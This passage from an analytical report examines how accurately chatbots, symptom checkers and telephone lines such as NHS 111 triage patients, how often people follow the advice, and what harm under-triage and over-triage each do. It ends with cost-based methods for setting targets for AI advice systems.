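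Interviews with another 24 people, who did use the tools themselves, suggest why ChatGPT raised urgency. One participant had been sure the problem could wait, but became confused because the chatbot listed the worst diagnoses first. Others got more possibilities than they could weigh, so they decided to see a doctor soon. People who feel confident in their own judgement may not consult a tool.

### The Oxford trial

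*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study in *Nature Medicine*, is the largest trial of chatbots with members of the public. Participants had to describe the problem themselves. The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would use at home, which mostly meant a search engine or the NHS website.

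Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. For each one, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Given the full scenario, the models alone chose the correct level in 56.3% of cases on average (GPT-4o 64.7%, Command R+ 55.5%, Llama 3 48.8%). People using the same models did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, not significantly different from the control group. Across all groups, 43% of answers were correct.

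The gap was much wider for naming a condition. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants included one in their final answer in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as participants who used the models.

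Part of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in seven of the 16. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

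The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the conditions the models suggested. The models offered an average of 2.2 per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Participants in all four groups of the Oxford study tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, whereas Kopka's volunteers mostly chose care that was more urgent than necessary. The mix of cases probably explains much of the difference. The Oxford scenarios included a clot in the lungs, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, which are hard to over-triage, while most of Kopka's cases needed a doctor's appointment or no care at all.

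The 2024 version of ChatGPT did not improve the decisions of Kopka's participants, even though they saw advice based on a complete description. Better questioning by the chatbot would therefore fix only part of the problem in the Oxford trial, because the advice also has to be clear enough for people to act on.

All three models date from 2024, and nobody in the trial was ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Simulated patients are a poor way to find out. When the team replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, 57.3% of the answers were at the correct level, and the results for individual scenarios only weakly matched those of real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong, whereas real people's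 answers are never that uniform.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that researchers should test the opening of a conversation separately. Its four test cases open with short, misspelled messages that make the medical problem sound harmless, and the danger emerges over later turns. The cases illustrate this pattern but are too few to show how common it is.

A developer can also change how the tool collects the description of symptoms. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared questionnaire and chat versions of the Symptomate checker, which their employer, Infermedica, makes. Both versions used the same statistical engine to work out the advice. The chat recorded a median of 36 findings per person, against 32 for the questionnaire. But only 54% of people who started the chat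 reached the advice, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. In an internal check, 73% of the items that the chat's language model extracted from users' messages were correct, so a richer description may also contain more errors.

### Do people follow the advice?

England's NHS 111 line provides the largest records of what people do after receiving advice. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) linked calls in London from 2013 to 2017 to the callers' next contact with urgent and emergency services. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

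| Advice (number of cases) | Did as advised | Went to an emergency department or called an ambulance instead | Used another service | No further contact recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance (123,627) | 69% | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Emergency department (137,897) | 42% | 1% | 23% | 34% |
| Primary or community care (654,443) | 35% | 7% | 4% | 54% |
| Self-care (257,949) | 83% | 5% | 12% | counts as following |

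The 35% compliance rate for primary care is probably much too low, because the data include out-of-hours GP visits but not ordinary appointments. Someone who saw their own doctor the next morning is counted under "no further contact". The low primary care figure also lowers the study's overall compliance rate of 49%.

The emergency department figure also depends on the method. In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) studied 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber and found that 68.6% of those advised to go to an emergency department went within 48 hours. The London team counted only the next service the caller used, so a person who saw an out-of-hours GP and then went to hospital counted as not complying. In Australia, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* found the same 68.6% compliance with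 emergency advice, 64.6% with advice to see a doctor within a day, and 77.5% with self-care advice. About two-thirds seems a reasonable working figure for compliance with emergency advice given by telephone.

Some people also seek more urgent care than they were advised to. In Yorkshire, 8.5% of callers told to use primary care and 18.2% of those in the self-care group went to an emergency department within two days. The 11% figure in later research combines the two groups, and four-fifths of those callers had been told to see a GP, dentist or pharmacist. The self-care group includes people who hung up before getting any advice, so the 18.2% is a flawed measure of how often people override advice. Half of those who went arrived within about an hour of the call, so some had probably already decided to go.

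These callers were often right to go. Hospitals admitted 36.7% of the people who went despite low-urgency advice, but only 15.8% of those who went on the line's advice. People who override reassurance differ as a group from other worried callers. Some will have got worse after the call, and others may have known something that the call handler's questions did not bring out.

Most of the evidence on apps and chatbots is about what users intend to do. Among users of the Dutch app, 75% of those advised to see their own GP in the daytime intended to do so, as did 61% of those advised to contact the out-of-hours clinic, 67% of those advised to care for themselves and 56% of those advised to wait and see. Among users who were telephoned, the most common reason given for not following the advice was that they had been unable to tell their whole story, so a poor description can undermine both the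 advice and the user's decision about whether to follow it.

Emergency advice from a website seems to carry little weight. Marecka and colleagues asked users whether they would follow Symptomate's recommendation.

| Advice | Would follow it, questionnaire | Would follow it, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| Routine appointment | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| Appointment within 24 hours | 33.1% | 30.6% |
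| Emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

The chat looks more persuasive at both ends of the scale, but the comparison is weak because users chose which version to use, and 31% of chat users answered the question compared with 6% of questionnaire users. Some users of a free public website may also have been trying it out with no serious symptoms, which would lower the rates for emergency advice in particular.

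Other studies report similar behaviour. Chambers and colleagues describe NHS pilots in which people were inclined to see a GP or look after themselves even though an online tool had told them to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department. In *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps*, an app advised one worried user to go to the emergency room, but the user waited until the next day because the symptoms had eased a little. In *A multinational survey of patient utilization*, only 27.9% of users said they would follow advice that differed from their original plan.

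Data on what people actually do after using a digital tool are harder to find. In the Dutch study of a web-based triage system that Chambers and colleagues cite, 20 of the 35 people who answered a follow-up survey (57%) had followed the advice. More recently, Cotte and colleagues looked at both the care people intended to seek and the care they actually used after consulting an AI checker. Cheng (2026), who summarised the study for the medical news site *2 Minute Medicine*, reports that users became less uncertain and used care more appropriately.

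People are more likely to follow wrong reassurance than a wrong alarm. Among over-triaged users of the Dutch app, 60% intended to follow its advice, so perhaps four in ten of the needless contacts it recommended would never have happened. Staying at home takes no effort, and 83% of the London callers advised to do so sought no further care. They are protected mainly by noticing if their symptoms worsen, so safety-net advice matters most for people who are told to stay at home.

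### How compliance changes the error rate

Take the invented service with 1,000 users, 50 of whom have emergencies. It sends 40 of the 50 to emergency care (a sensitivity of 80%), along with 120 of the 950 others. Let *s* be the sensitivity, *a* the share of people who go when told to, and *b* the share who go without being told to. Then:

Share of emergencies that reach emergency care = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

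If a tool catches 80% of emergencies, 70% of people go when told to, and 10% of the others go anyway, then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of people with emergencies reach emergency care promptly. The 70% and 10% are close to the Yorkshire figures. The tool missed 20% of the emergencies, but 42% of people with emergencies fail to reach emergency care promptly. The table adds two other cases.

| What people do | Emergencies that reach emergency care (of 50) | Others who go there (of 950) |
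|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the advice | 40 (80%) | 120 (13%) |
| 70% go when told to, 10% go anyway | 29 (58%) | 167 (18%) |
| 24% go when told to, 10% go anyway | 11 (21%) | 112 (12%) |
| As in the second row, but 90% of real emergencies go when told to and 50% go anyway | 41 (82%) | 167 (18%) |

The third row uses the best rate for emergency department advice in the Symptomate survey. At that rate, a tool with 80% sensitivity gets about one in five emergencies to hospital. The last row assumes that seriously ill people are better at sensing when to go. The Yorkshire admissions make this plausible, but the 90% and 50% are guesses. In that case, people correct as many of the tool's errors as they add of their own. Vignette tests can't show which row is closest to the truth for a given app.

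Starting from the second row, the formula gives three more emergencies reaching hospital if the tool's sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. If instead 85% of people went when told to, rather than 70%, six more emergencies would reach hospital, but so would another 18 people who didn't need to come.

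## What harm does each kind of error do?

A missed emergency usually delays care. The patient gets worse or stays worried, then calls again or goes to hospital some hours later, and most patients probably recover about as well as they would have without the delay. Neither the Swiss nor the Singapore telephone study found an under-triaged patient who needed intensive care. But a few missed patients die. An under-triage rate counts a delay of a few hours and a death as one error each, so two services with the same rate can do very different amounts of harm.

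### Deaths after telephone triage

*Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances* (Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Irish government, covered 14 studies of telephone and other remote triage. In one study of patients rated as not needing an ambulance, 8.6% were admitted to hospital within a day and 0.12% died the same day, or about 70 admissions for each death. By 30 days, 1.5% had died. Death rates were far lower in two studies of callers with chest pain who were not sent to emergency care. Among young adults, 0.02% died within seven days, and among callers aged 36 and over, 0.2% died within 30 days.

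These death rates depend heavily on who calls. Someone with advanced cancer may die three weeks after a sound decision to send a GP. The studies had no comparison group of callers who got more urgent advice, so they can't show how many deaths earlier care would have prevented. Burns and colleagues rated all of the evidence as very low certainty.

One study in the review used a more informative measure, whether callers with Covid-19 symptoms later died or needed organ support. Triage identified 81% of those who did so within three days and 74% of those who did so within 30 days. The lower figure at 30 days suggests that some of the missed callers became seriously ill only after the call. In a later phase, after loss of taste and smell was added to the list of symptoms, sensitivity rose to 86%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 38.5% to 48.5%.

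Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they are too small. *Effects of Telephone Consultation on Safety, Service Use, Patient Satisfaction, and Workload* (Chair, Chien and colleagues, 2024) covers eight trials with 40,002 participants in total. None reported more deaths, emergency department visits or hospital admissions with telephone consultation, though not every trial measured all three. Only one of the trials comparing telephone consultation with usual care counted deaths, and it had too few participants to detect a difference.

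The five trials that compared telephone consultation with usual care were too small to rule out rare deaths from bad advice. They had 20,392 participants in total, so if bad telephone advice killed one caller in 20,000, we would expect no more than one such death in the trials. England's NHS 111 line gets 20.6 million calls a year, and nearly 18% of those callers give up before speaking to anyone (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026, *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call prior*). At the same hypothetical rate, the remaining calls would lead to about 850 deaths a year.

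### Illnesses in which hours matter

Under-triage is dangerous mostly in a small group of conditions that treatment can stop early on but may not be able to reverse later. In a heart attack, heart muscle keeps dying while the artery is blocked. Sepsis, the body's damaging reaction to an infection, can progress from a fever to organ failure within hours. Diabetic ketoacidosis can look like a stomach bug at first, but it gets steadily worse until the patient receives insulin and fluids.

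In Dutch out-of-hours studies that Burns and colleagues reviewed, telephone triage missed 21.5% of callers with acute coronary syndrome and 26.5% of those with a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The coronary study used the one-hour cut-off usual in Dutch research, so its misses included both callers offered a GP appointment within three hours and callers given only telephone advice. The 21.5% combines these two groups, although callers given only advice are in much more danger.

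The 14 studies counted deaths, admissions and missed diagnoses, but did not measure how long care was delayed for the patients who were missed. The extra risk from each hour at home after wrong advice is therefore unknown for these three conditions and for others. The best measurements of delay in this literature start when the patient arrives at the hospital.

### What coroners have found

Coroners in England must write a report when an inquest gives them reason to fear further deaths from the same cause. Several of these reports concern missed sepsis. Oscar Keenan was one month old when his parents rang 111 in June 2024. Leach (2025), the assistant coroner, writes in *Oscar Keenan* that the service asked a GP to call back within the hour. The GP called, told the parents to take Oscar straight to the nearest emergency department, and warned the hospital. Oscar died there of sepsis the same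 day. Leach concluded that the 111 algorithm was not effective at assessing a newborn who is getting worse, particularly when the baby's breathing has changed. The head of the ambulance service told BBC News (*Coroner raises concerns over 111 after baby death*) that the service should have sent an ambulance.

The first triage decision got a doctor on the line within an hour, so it was not reckless. The error may have delayed his care by about an hour, and nobody can say whether that hour would have saved him.

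Other cases went wrong in other ways:

- Oliver Shelley's parents described his condition very clearly and told the call handler that they feared meningitis, but the handler did not recognise the danger, according to the coroner's report, *Oliver Shelley*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. In its reply, NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), the health service repeats the coroner's complaint that handlers on 111 and 999 have no sepsis pathway to follow.
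- Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died of sepsis in July 2022 after his mother had made several calls to 999 and 111 over three days. The inquest heard that a caller reporting breathing problems would probably get a different ambulance response depending on which of two triage systems took the call, as *Theo Tuikubulau*, also from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, records.
- Alexander Davidson, who was 17, developed sepsis after gallstone pancreatitis and died in 2018. He had "struggled to comprehend" the medical terms in his 111 calls, according to HSJ's *Another coroner warns of future deaths if action is not taken to*.

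Coroners' reports can't show how often triage errors lead to death, because they cover only cases where someone died. They are also one-sided, because each recommends a more sensitive system, while the patients who would wait longer if every feverish child went to hospital don't give evidence at inquests.

### What a needless visit costs the person who makes it

Most over-triaged people lose a few hours. Burns and colleagues describe a regional telephone line for pregnant women, where more than three-quarters of the callers referred to hospital went home after a consultation. The hours lost depend on how busy the hospital is. *Effect of crowding on length of stay for common chief complaints in the emergency department* reports that patients with minor problems stayed an average of 227 minutes when the department was crowded and 125 minutes when it wasn't.

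The other harms to the user are harder to measure. Ceney and colleagues argue that needless advice to seek care causes anxiety and leads some people to pay for private treatment, but they did not measure either. We also know almost nothing about how often a needless visit leads to tests that find something harmless, which then needs more tests, though this may be the most serious harm that over-triage does to the user.

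### How waiting is linked to death

The most serious harm over-triage could do is to other patients. If people with minor problems lengthen the queue, sicker people wait longer, and long waits are associated with more deaths. The largest study of admission delays, *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (Jones and colleagues, 2022), used records of 5.2 million patients admitted through major English emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, deprivation and crowding, the risk of death within 30 days rose steadily with time in the department from five hours to twelve, beyond which times were not accurately recorded. Jones and colleagues estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours.

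Three other studies had similar results. *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), from Britain's Office for National Statistics, covered people who went home as well as those admitted, but left out the most critical cases. *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding* (Howlett, Cameron and Wood, 2026) examined "boarding", the wait for a ward bed after the emergency team has finished its assessment. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* covered a single condition.

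| Study | Patients | Delay | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 5.2 million admitted | More than 6–8 hours before reaching a ward | 1 extra per 82 delayed patients |
| ONS | 6.7 million, admitted or sent home | 12 hours in the department instead of 2 | Odds 2.1 times as high |
| Howlett and colleagues | 49,034 medical admissions | Each extra 4 hours waiting for a bed | Odds 8.4% higher |
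| Hip fracture study | 6,170 | More than 4 hours before reaching a ward | 44% higher |

The relative risks sound more alarming than the absolute ones. According to ONS figures, a 20-year-old who spends two hours in the emergency department has a 0.02% chance of dying within 30 days of leaving. After twelve hours, the odds are 4.6 times as high, or about seven extra deaths per 10,000 such patients.

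All four studies are observational. Patients who are harder to diagnose stay longer and die more often, and no adjustment fully removes that effect. ONS had no data on overcrowding and says it cannot tell whether long stays cause the deaths. Jones and colleagues found that mortality rose steadily with each hour, which makes a causal effect more believable, but its size is uncertain. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) estimate of 15,860 deaths associated with long waits in England in 2025 is also uncertain, because it rests on the same kind of association.

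These figures also don't apply to a missed emergency at home, because a patient on a hospital trolley has already had an assessment and has staff nearby. Someone at home has neither, but may be at an earlier stage of the illness.

### Do minor cases cause the long waits?

Over-triage does this kind of harm only if the extra visitors slow down care for sicker people, and the evidence for this is mixed. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) covered 4.1 million visits to 110 emergency departments in Ontario. For every ten extra patients with minor problems in an eight-hour period, sicker patients stayed 5.4 minutes longer on average and waited 2.1 minutes longer to see a doctor. The average department had about 17 sicker patients in each period, so one needless visit corresponded to about nine extra minutes in their combined stay.

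*What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have on emergency department length of stay?* (Squires, Mason and colleagues, 2023) is a British simulation of one large teaching hospital where 20% of attenders had needed no more than advice, a prescription or a urine test. Removing all of them in the model cut the average stay of the other patients from 239 to 185 minutes. In Ontario, the figures imply that removing every minor case, about half of all visits, would save each sicker patient only nine or ten minutes.

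Part of the gap may come from how full the departments were. In the simulation, removing the first third of the minor cases saved 29 minutes, the second third 16 and the last third nine, because queues grow fastest when staff and cubicles are nearly all in use. The Ontario data date from 2002–03 and average over quiet and busy periods. The simulation is also limited, because it relies on four staff members' estimates of how long most tasks take. A needless visit probably adds almost nothing to other patients' waits on a quiet morning, but may add much more than nine minutes on a busy winter evening.

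The longest waits are for a ward bed, and minor cases are not the main reason for them. In the data of Howlett and colleagues, medical patients accounted for two-thirds of admissions and 81% of the time spent boarding, or waiting for a ward bed. RCEM reports that an average of 12,906 patients a day were fit to leave hospital but still there. CAEP, the Canadian emergency physicians' association, cites several international bodies that call the shortage of inpatient beds the main cause of overcrowding. Someone with a strained muscle who goes home after an electrocardiogram uses a cubicle and a nurse's time but not a ward bed. Most of the deaths linked to long waits therefore can't be attributed to over-triage.

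The harm can spread beyond the emergency department. Howlett and colleagues estimate that in a 25-bed department, every five additional medical patients waiting for a ward are associated with ambulance response times 7.9 minutes longer for Category 2 calls, which include suspected heart attacks and strokes, and 51.9 minutes longer for less urgent Category 3 calls. Over-triage can also tie up ambulances directly when a service sends one to someone who doesn't need it.

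### Has remote triage raised or lowered demand?

Health services often introduce telephone lines and symptom checkers to take pressure off hospitals and GPs. Evaluations of NHS 111 found little sign that this happened. *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2013) compared four pilot areas with three control areas. In the first year, emergency department attendances did not change, and ambulance incidents rose by 2.9%. Calls to the older NHS Direct line fell by 19%, but activity across the urgent care system was between 4.7% and 12% higher per month, depending on the site.

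NHS 111 online seems to have added contacts without replacing any phone calls. *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Simpson, Jacques and colleagues, 2022) studied 18 areas and found no change in the number of calls. For every 1,000 online contacts, the two services together made 6.7% more recommendations to call an ambulance, 5.0% more to attend an emergency department or urgent treatment centre, and 5.1% more to contact primary care. Many people ignore these recommendations, so the rise in visits must have been smaller.

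*eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that, of 661,987 online sessions completed in April 2024, 10% ended with ambulance advice, 11% with emergency treatment advice and only 8% with self-care advice. The self-care share is about half that of the telephone line.

In the trials that Chair and colleagues pooled, telephone consultation in general practice cut face-to-face contacts with a doctor on the first day by about 60%, but two trials found no difference in the cost of doctors' and nurses' time over 28 days. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* reports that when practices switched to telephoning every patient first, emergency admissions rose by 2%. Emergency department attendance stayed the same overall, with large increases for some practices and large decreases for others.

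For symptom checkers, the usual source is the audit by Ceney and colleagues, who ran 50 vignettes through twelve checkers in early 2020 and compared the advice with British guidelines. In their triage results, 112 of 449 answers (25%) were too urgent, since 259 were at the right level and 371 were at the right level or above it. These results don't support their headline figure, that 51.0% of answers called for more resources than the guidelines did. The contradiction is plainest for emergencies, where they count 73 of 149 answers as using extra resources although only one was more urgent than the guidelines advised.

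The figure for self-care cases holds up. The checkers sent about 52% of these cases to a health service, four-fifths of those to primary care, so the extra load would fall mostly on GPs. The share sent to a health service ranged from 12.5% to 87.5% across individual checkers. The researchers priced the extra care at the average cost of a visit, which probably overstates the cost of one more visit. Squires and colleagues assumed that diverting minor cases would not reduce a hospital's costs, since the staff are there anyway.

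All of these estimates leave out what people would have done without the tool. In the German trial of Ada and ChatGPT, participants at first rarely chose self-care, even for cases that needed nothing more. If real users are as cautious, over-triage mostly confirms visits they already planned, and the extra demand is much smaller than the error rate. Claims of savings have the same problem. Burns and colleagues calculate "avoidance rates" of more than 80% for several telephone services by counting every caller whom the service did not send to an emergency department, including those who never meant to go. Lewis and colleagues note that other evidence suggests 111 prevents a considerable number of unnecessary hospital visits, so its net effect is still unclear.

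### Who bears each error

Under-triage harms the person who asked for advice and their family. Over-triage wastes some of the user's time and perhaps money, but part of the harm falls on people who never used the service, such as a patient further back in the queue or someone at home waiting for an ambulance. The user may even prefer over-triage, because a needless visit is reassuring and other people bear part of the harm.

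The patients harmed when over-triage crowds emergency departments are mostly old and already ill. ONS found that an 80-year-old who spent two hours in the department had a 0.8% risk of death within 30 days of leaving it, 40 times the risk of a 20-year-old, so even a modest relative increase in risk means more deaths among the old. Their families will almost never learn that crowding played a part. A missed emergency involves an identifiable patient and sometimes leads to an inquest, so services that fear inquests have good reason to lean towards over-triage even where it does more harm overall.

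Both errors probably harm poorer people more. Chair and colleagues note that the most frequent users of telephone lines are often women, the very young and the old, migrants, ethnic minorities and people in poverty. Using a line more often exposes people to more of its mistakes. Callers who struggle with the language or the medical terms, as Alexander Davidson did, are also more likely to be misunderstood.

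In countries where patients pay for care, advice to go to an emergency department can leave an uninsured person with a large bill for a strained muscle. Someone without a car may need a taxi at night, or may not go at all. Under-triage can also hurt these patients more, because getting a second opinion despite false reassurance is expensive for them but easy for an insured person with a car. ChatGPT Health's advice did not change significantly when a vignette mentioned an obstacle to getting care, so patients have to decide for themselves whether the journey is worth it. The size of these burdens is unknown because studies of triage errors rarely record patients' insurance or access to transport.

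## How should unequal costs set the targets for an AI advice system?

Anyone who sets a target for an AI advice system has to decide how many needless emergency referrals they would accept to prevent one missed emergency. The evidence on harm is too thin to determine that number, but every cut-off between "go now" and "wait" implies one, even if nobody states it.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a person has an emergency. C_under is the extra harm if someone with an emergency is not sent to emergency care, and C_over is the extra harm, to that person and to others, if someone without an emergency is sent. Advising the person to wait then costs *p* × C_under on average, and sending them costs (1 − *p*) × C_over. Sending them is better when the first is larger, which happens when:

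*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, trace the rule to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when doctors should treat. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it can be used without putting a monetary value on a death.

| One miss is as bad as | Advise emergency care when the probability exceeds |
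|---|---|
| 10 needless referrals | 9.1% (1 in 11) |
| 50 needless referrals | 2.0% (1 in 51) |
| 100 needless referrals | 1.0% (1 in 101) |

Suppose the man with the tight chest has the average risk among the Dutch callers with chest discomfort, 12% of whom had acute coronary syndrome. Sending him to emergency care is right if a miss is more than about 7.3 times (88 ÷ 12) as bad as a needless trip, and most people would probably say it is. For a caller with a 1% risk, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad, and people would disagree much more about whether it is.

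The threshold applies to one person's probability of having an emergency, which already reflects how rare emergencies are among people like them. It can therefore stay the same when a tool moves from a hospital waiting room to people's homes, but the list of symptoms that justifies a referral has to change. The same symptoms mean a lower risk where emergencies are rarer.

### Which symptom checkers were better, those of 2015 or 2020?

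The audits of 2015 and 2020 found two patterns of error. These figures come from the confusion matrices that Schmieding and colleagues published, reduced to the question of whether the person needs emergency care.

| | 2015 checkers | 2020 checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 27 of 130 (20.8%) | 86 of 202 (42.6%) |
| Other cases sent to emergency care | 64 of 255 (25.1%) | 32 of 398 (8.0%) |

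Let π be the share of users who have an emergency, and let *R* be the number of needless referrals that are as bad as one miss. The average cost per user, counted in needless referrals, is:

π × miss rate × *R* + (1 − π) × needless referral rate

The 2015 checkers missed 21.8 percentage points fewer of the emergencies and needlessly sent 17.1 points more of the other cases. Their pattern is therefore better when π × 21.8 × *R* is larger than (1 − π) × 17.1, or:

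*R* > 0.78 × (1 − π) / π

If a third of users have emergencies, as in the audits, the 2015 pattern is better when a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless referral. That threshold rises to about 15 if 5% of users have emergencies and 77 if 1% do. The next table adds two policies that need no software: sending nobody to emergency care and sending everybody. Each cell gives the values of *R* for which that option is best.

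| Users with an emergency | Send nobody | 2020 pattern | 2015 pattern | Send everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 7 | above 7 |
| 5% | below 2.7 | 2.7 to 15 | 15 to 69 | above 69 |
| 1% | below 14 | 14 to 77 | 77 to 357 | above 357 |

Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a needless referral should prefer the 2020 pattern if 5% of users have emergencies. At the same ratio, even the 2020 checkers do more harm than good if only 1% of users have emergencies, and referring everyone is better than using either set of checkers if a third do. These results assume the checkers make errors at the same rates on real users as on textbook cases. Real emergencies are probably harder to spot, which would change the break-even points.

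A health service can't use plain accuracy on a balanced test to choose a tool for its patients, because that measure weights under-triage and over-triage equally and depends on the share of emergencies in the test set. When a third of cases are emergencies, the 2020 pattern is 80% accurate at separating emergencies from other cases, and the 2015 pattern is 76% accurate. Three-level accuracy reverses the order, with 59% for the 2020 pattern and 61% for the 2015 pattern.

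In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make a general case against choosing medical models by accuracy. They call a measure "improper" if a model with wrong probabilities can be expected to outscore one with the right probabilities. Accuracy is improper at every decision threshold except 50%. When they corrected a cancer model that underestimated risk, several of its accuracy-type scores got worse.

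*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization* (2026) tested language models on questions that patients had sent online. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate of all the set-ups, 5.3%, but not the best overall score.

### Adding up the costs

A cost table assigns a penalty to each kind of error. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) uses one for 200 invented patients with fever, based on records from Nigerian health centres. The right decision was to treat the patient at the centre, refer them the same day, or refer them immediately. The "balanced" version of the table assigns 20 penalty points for treating an emergency at the centre, 8 for referring it later that day, and 3 for referring a minor case immediately.

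Reporting the level of care advised for each missed emergency is more informative than a single miss rate because it distinguishes a short delay from no care at all. An earlier safety score counted an emergency as safe unless the model advised treatment at the centre, and all three models scored 100%. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had advised a same-day referral in 77 of the 100 emergencies, when the patients needed to leave at once.

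The researchers then varied the costs to represent different health systems, and a different option performed best each time. When missed emergencies cost the most, the best option was a rule that referred everyone immediately. Half of the test cases were emergencies, so that rule could be wrong at most half the time. It would do far worse among ordinary patients.

The balanced result looks wrong, however. The paper ranks Llama 3.3 70B first with an average cost of 1.86, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1.91. Applying the balanced costs to the errors the paper reports gives 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama and 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude, so Claude should be first. Referring everyone immediately would have an average cost of 1.2, which is lower than the paper's figure for either model. The example still shows how a cost table works, but its rankings shouldn't guide the choice of model.

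### Net benefit

Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which counts the emergencies a tool finds and subtracts its needless referrals at the agreed exchange rate:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of emergencies sent to emergency care, FP the number of needless referrals, N the number of users and *t* the threshold probability. The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) equals C_over/C_under, so when C_under is 50 times C_over, each needless referral subtracts one-fiftieth of what a correctly referred emergency adds to the score. A tool is worth using at a given ratio only if it scores higher than both sending everybody to emergency care and sending nobody, and sending nobody always scores zero.

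This table applies the formula to 1,000 users, 50 of whom have emergencies. The results are in emergencies found, after the deduction.

| One miss is as bad as | 2015 pattern | 2020 pattern | Send everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 needless referrals | 15.8 | 21.1 | −45.0 |
| 50 needless referrals | 34.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| 100 needless referrals | 37.2 | 27.9 | 40.5 |

The bottom row shows the limits of a fixed ratio. No health service could cope if every user of a symptom checker went to hospital, and each extra visit does more harm as the emergency department fills up. A ratio of 100 to 1 may be reasonable for one more referral on a quiet day, but it would not be reasonable for 950 more.

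Net benefit doesn't require agreement on one ratio, because evaluators can plot it over a range of ratios. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of surgery for ovarian tumours, where clinicians in different countries gave answers from 5% to 40% when asked what risk of cancer would justify a bigger operation. At 5%, a clinician would accept 19 needless operations per cancer treated, and at 40%, only 1.5. The model they tested beat both default policies across that range, so the disagreement didn't affect whether to use it. In emergency care, *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* has already applied net benefit to the rules that ambulance crews use.

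### A ceiling on misses

The simplest target is a limit on missed emergencies. A health service might require a tool to miss no more than 5% of them, then choose the cut-off that meets this limit with the fewest needless referrals. The public can understand such a rule, and an inspector can check it.

Van Calster and colleagues object that a minimum sensitivity has no basis in decision theory. The same minimum can require very different thresholds, depending on how common the condition is and how well the tool tells cases from non-cases. For example, the INTERCHEST score for chest pain missed 5.6% of major events even at its lowest tested cut-off, so a service using it would have to refer practically everyone to meet a 5% ceiling on missed events.

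A ceiling on under-triage works better as a limit added to a cost calculation than as the only target. It suits fast-moving conditions such as heart attack, sepsis and ketoacidosis, where an average over all users could hide a serious weakness.

### Do the trauma benchmarks transfer?

The American College of Surgeons has for years recommended limits on under-triage and over-triage when ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured person straight to a specialist trauma centre. Publications quote the limits differently. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* gives under-triage below 5% and over-triage of 25–30%. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* says the College lowered its over-triage limit from 30–50% to 25–35% in 2014, while *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* still gives up to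 50%.

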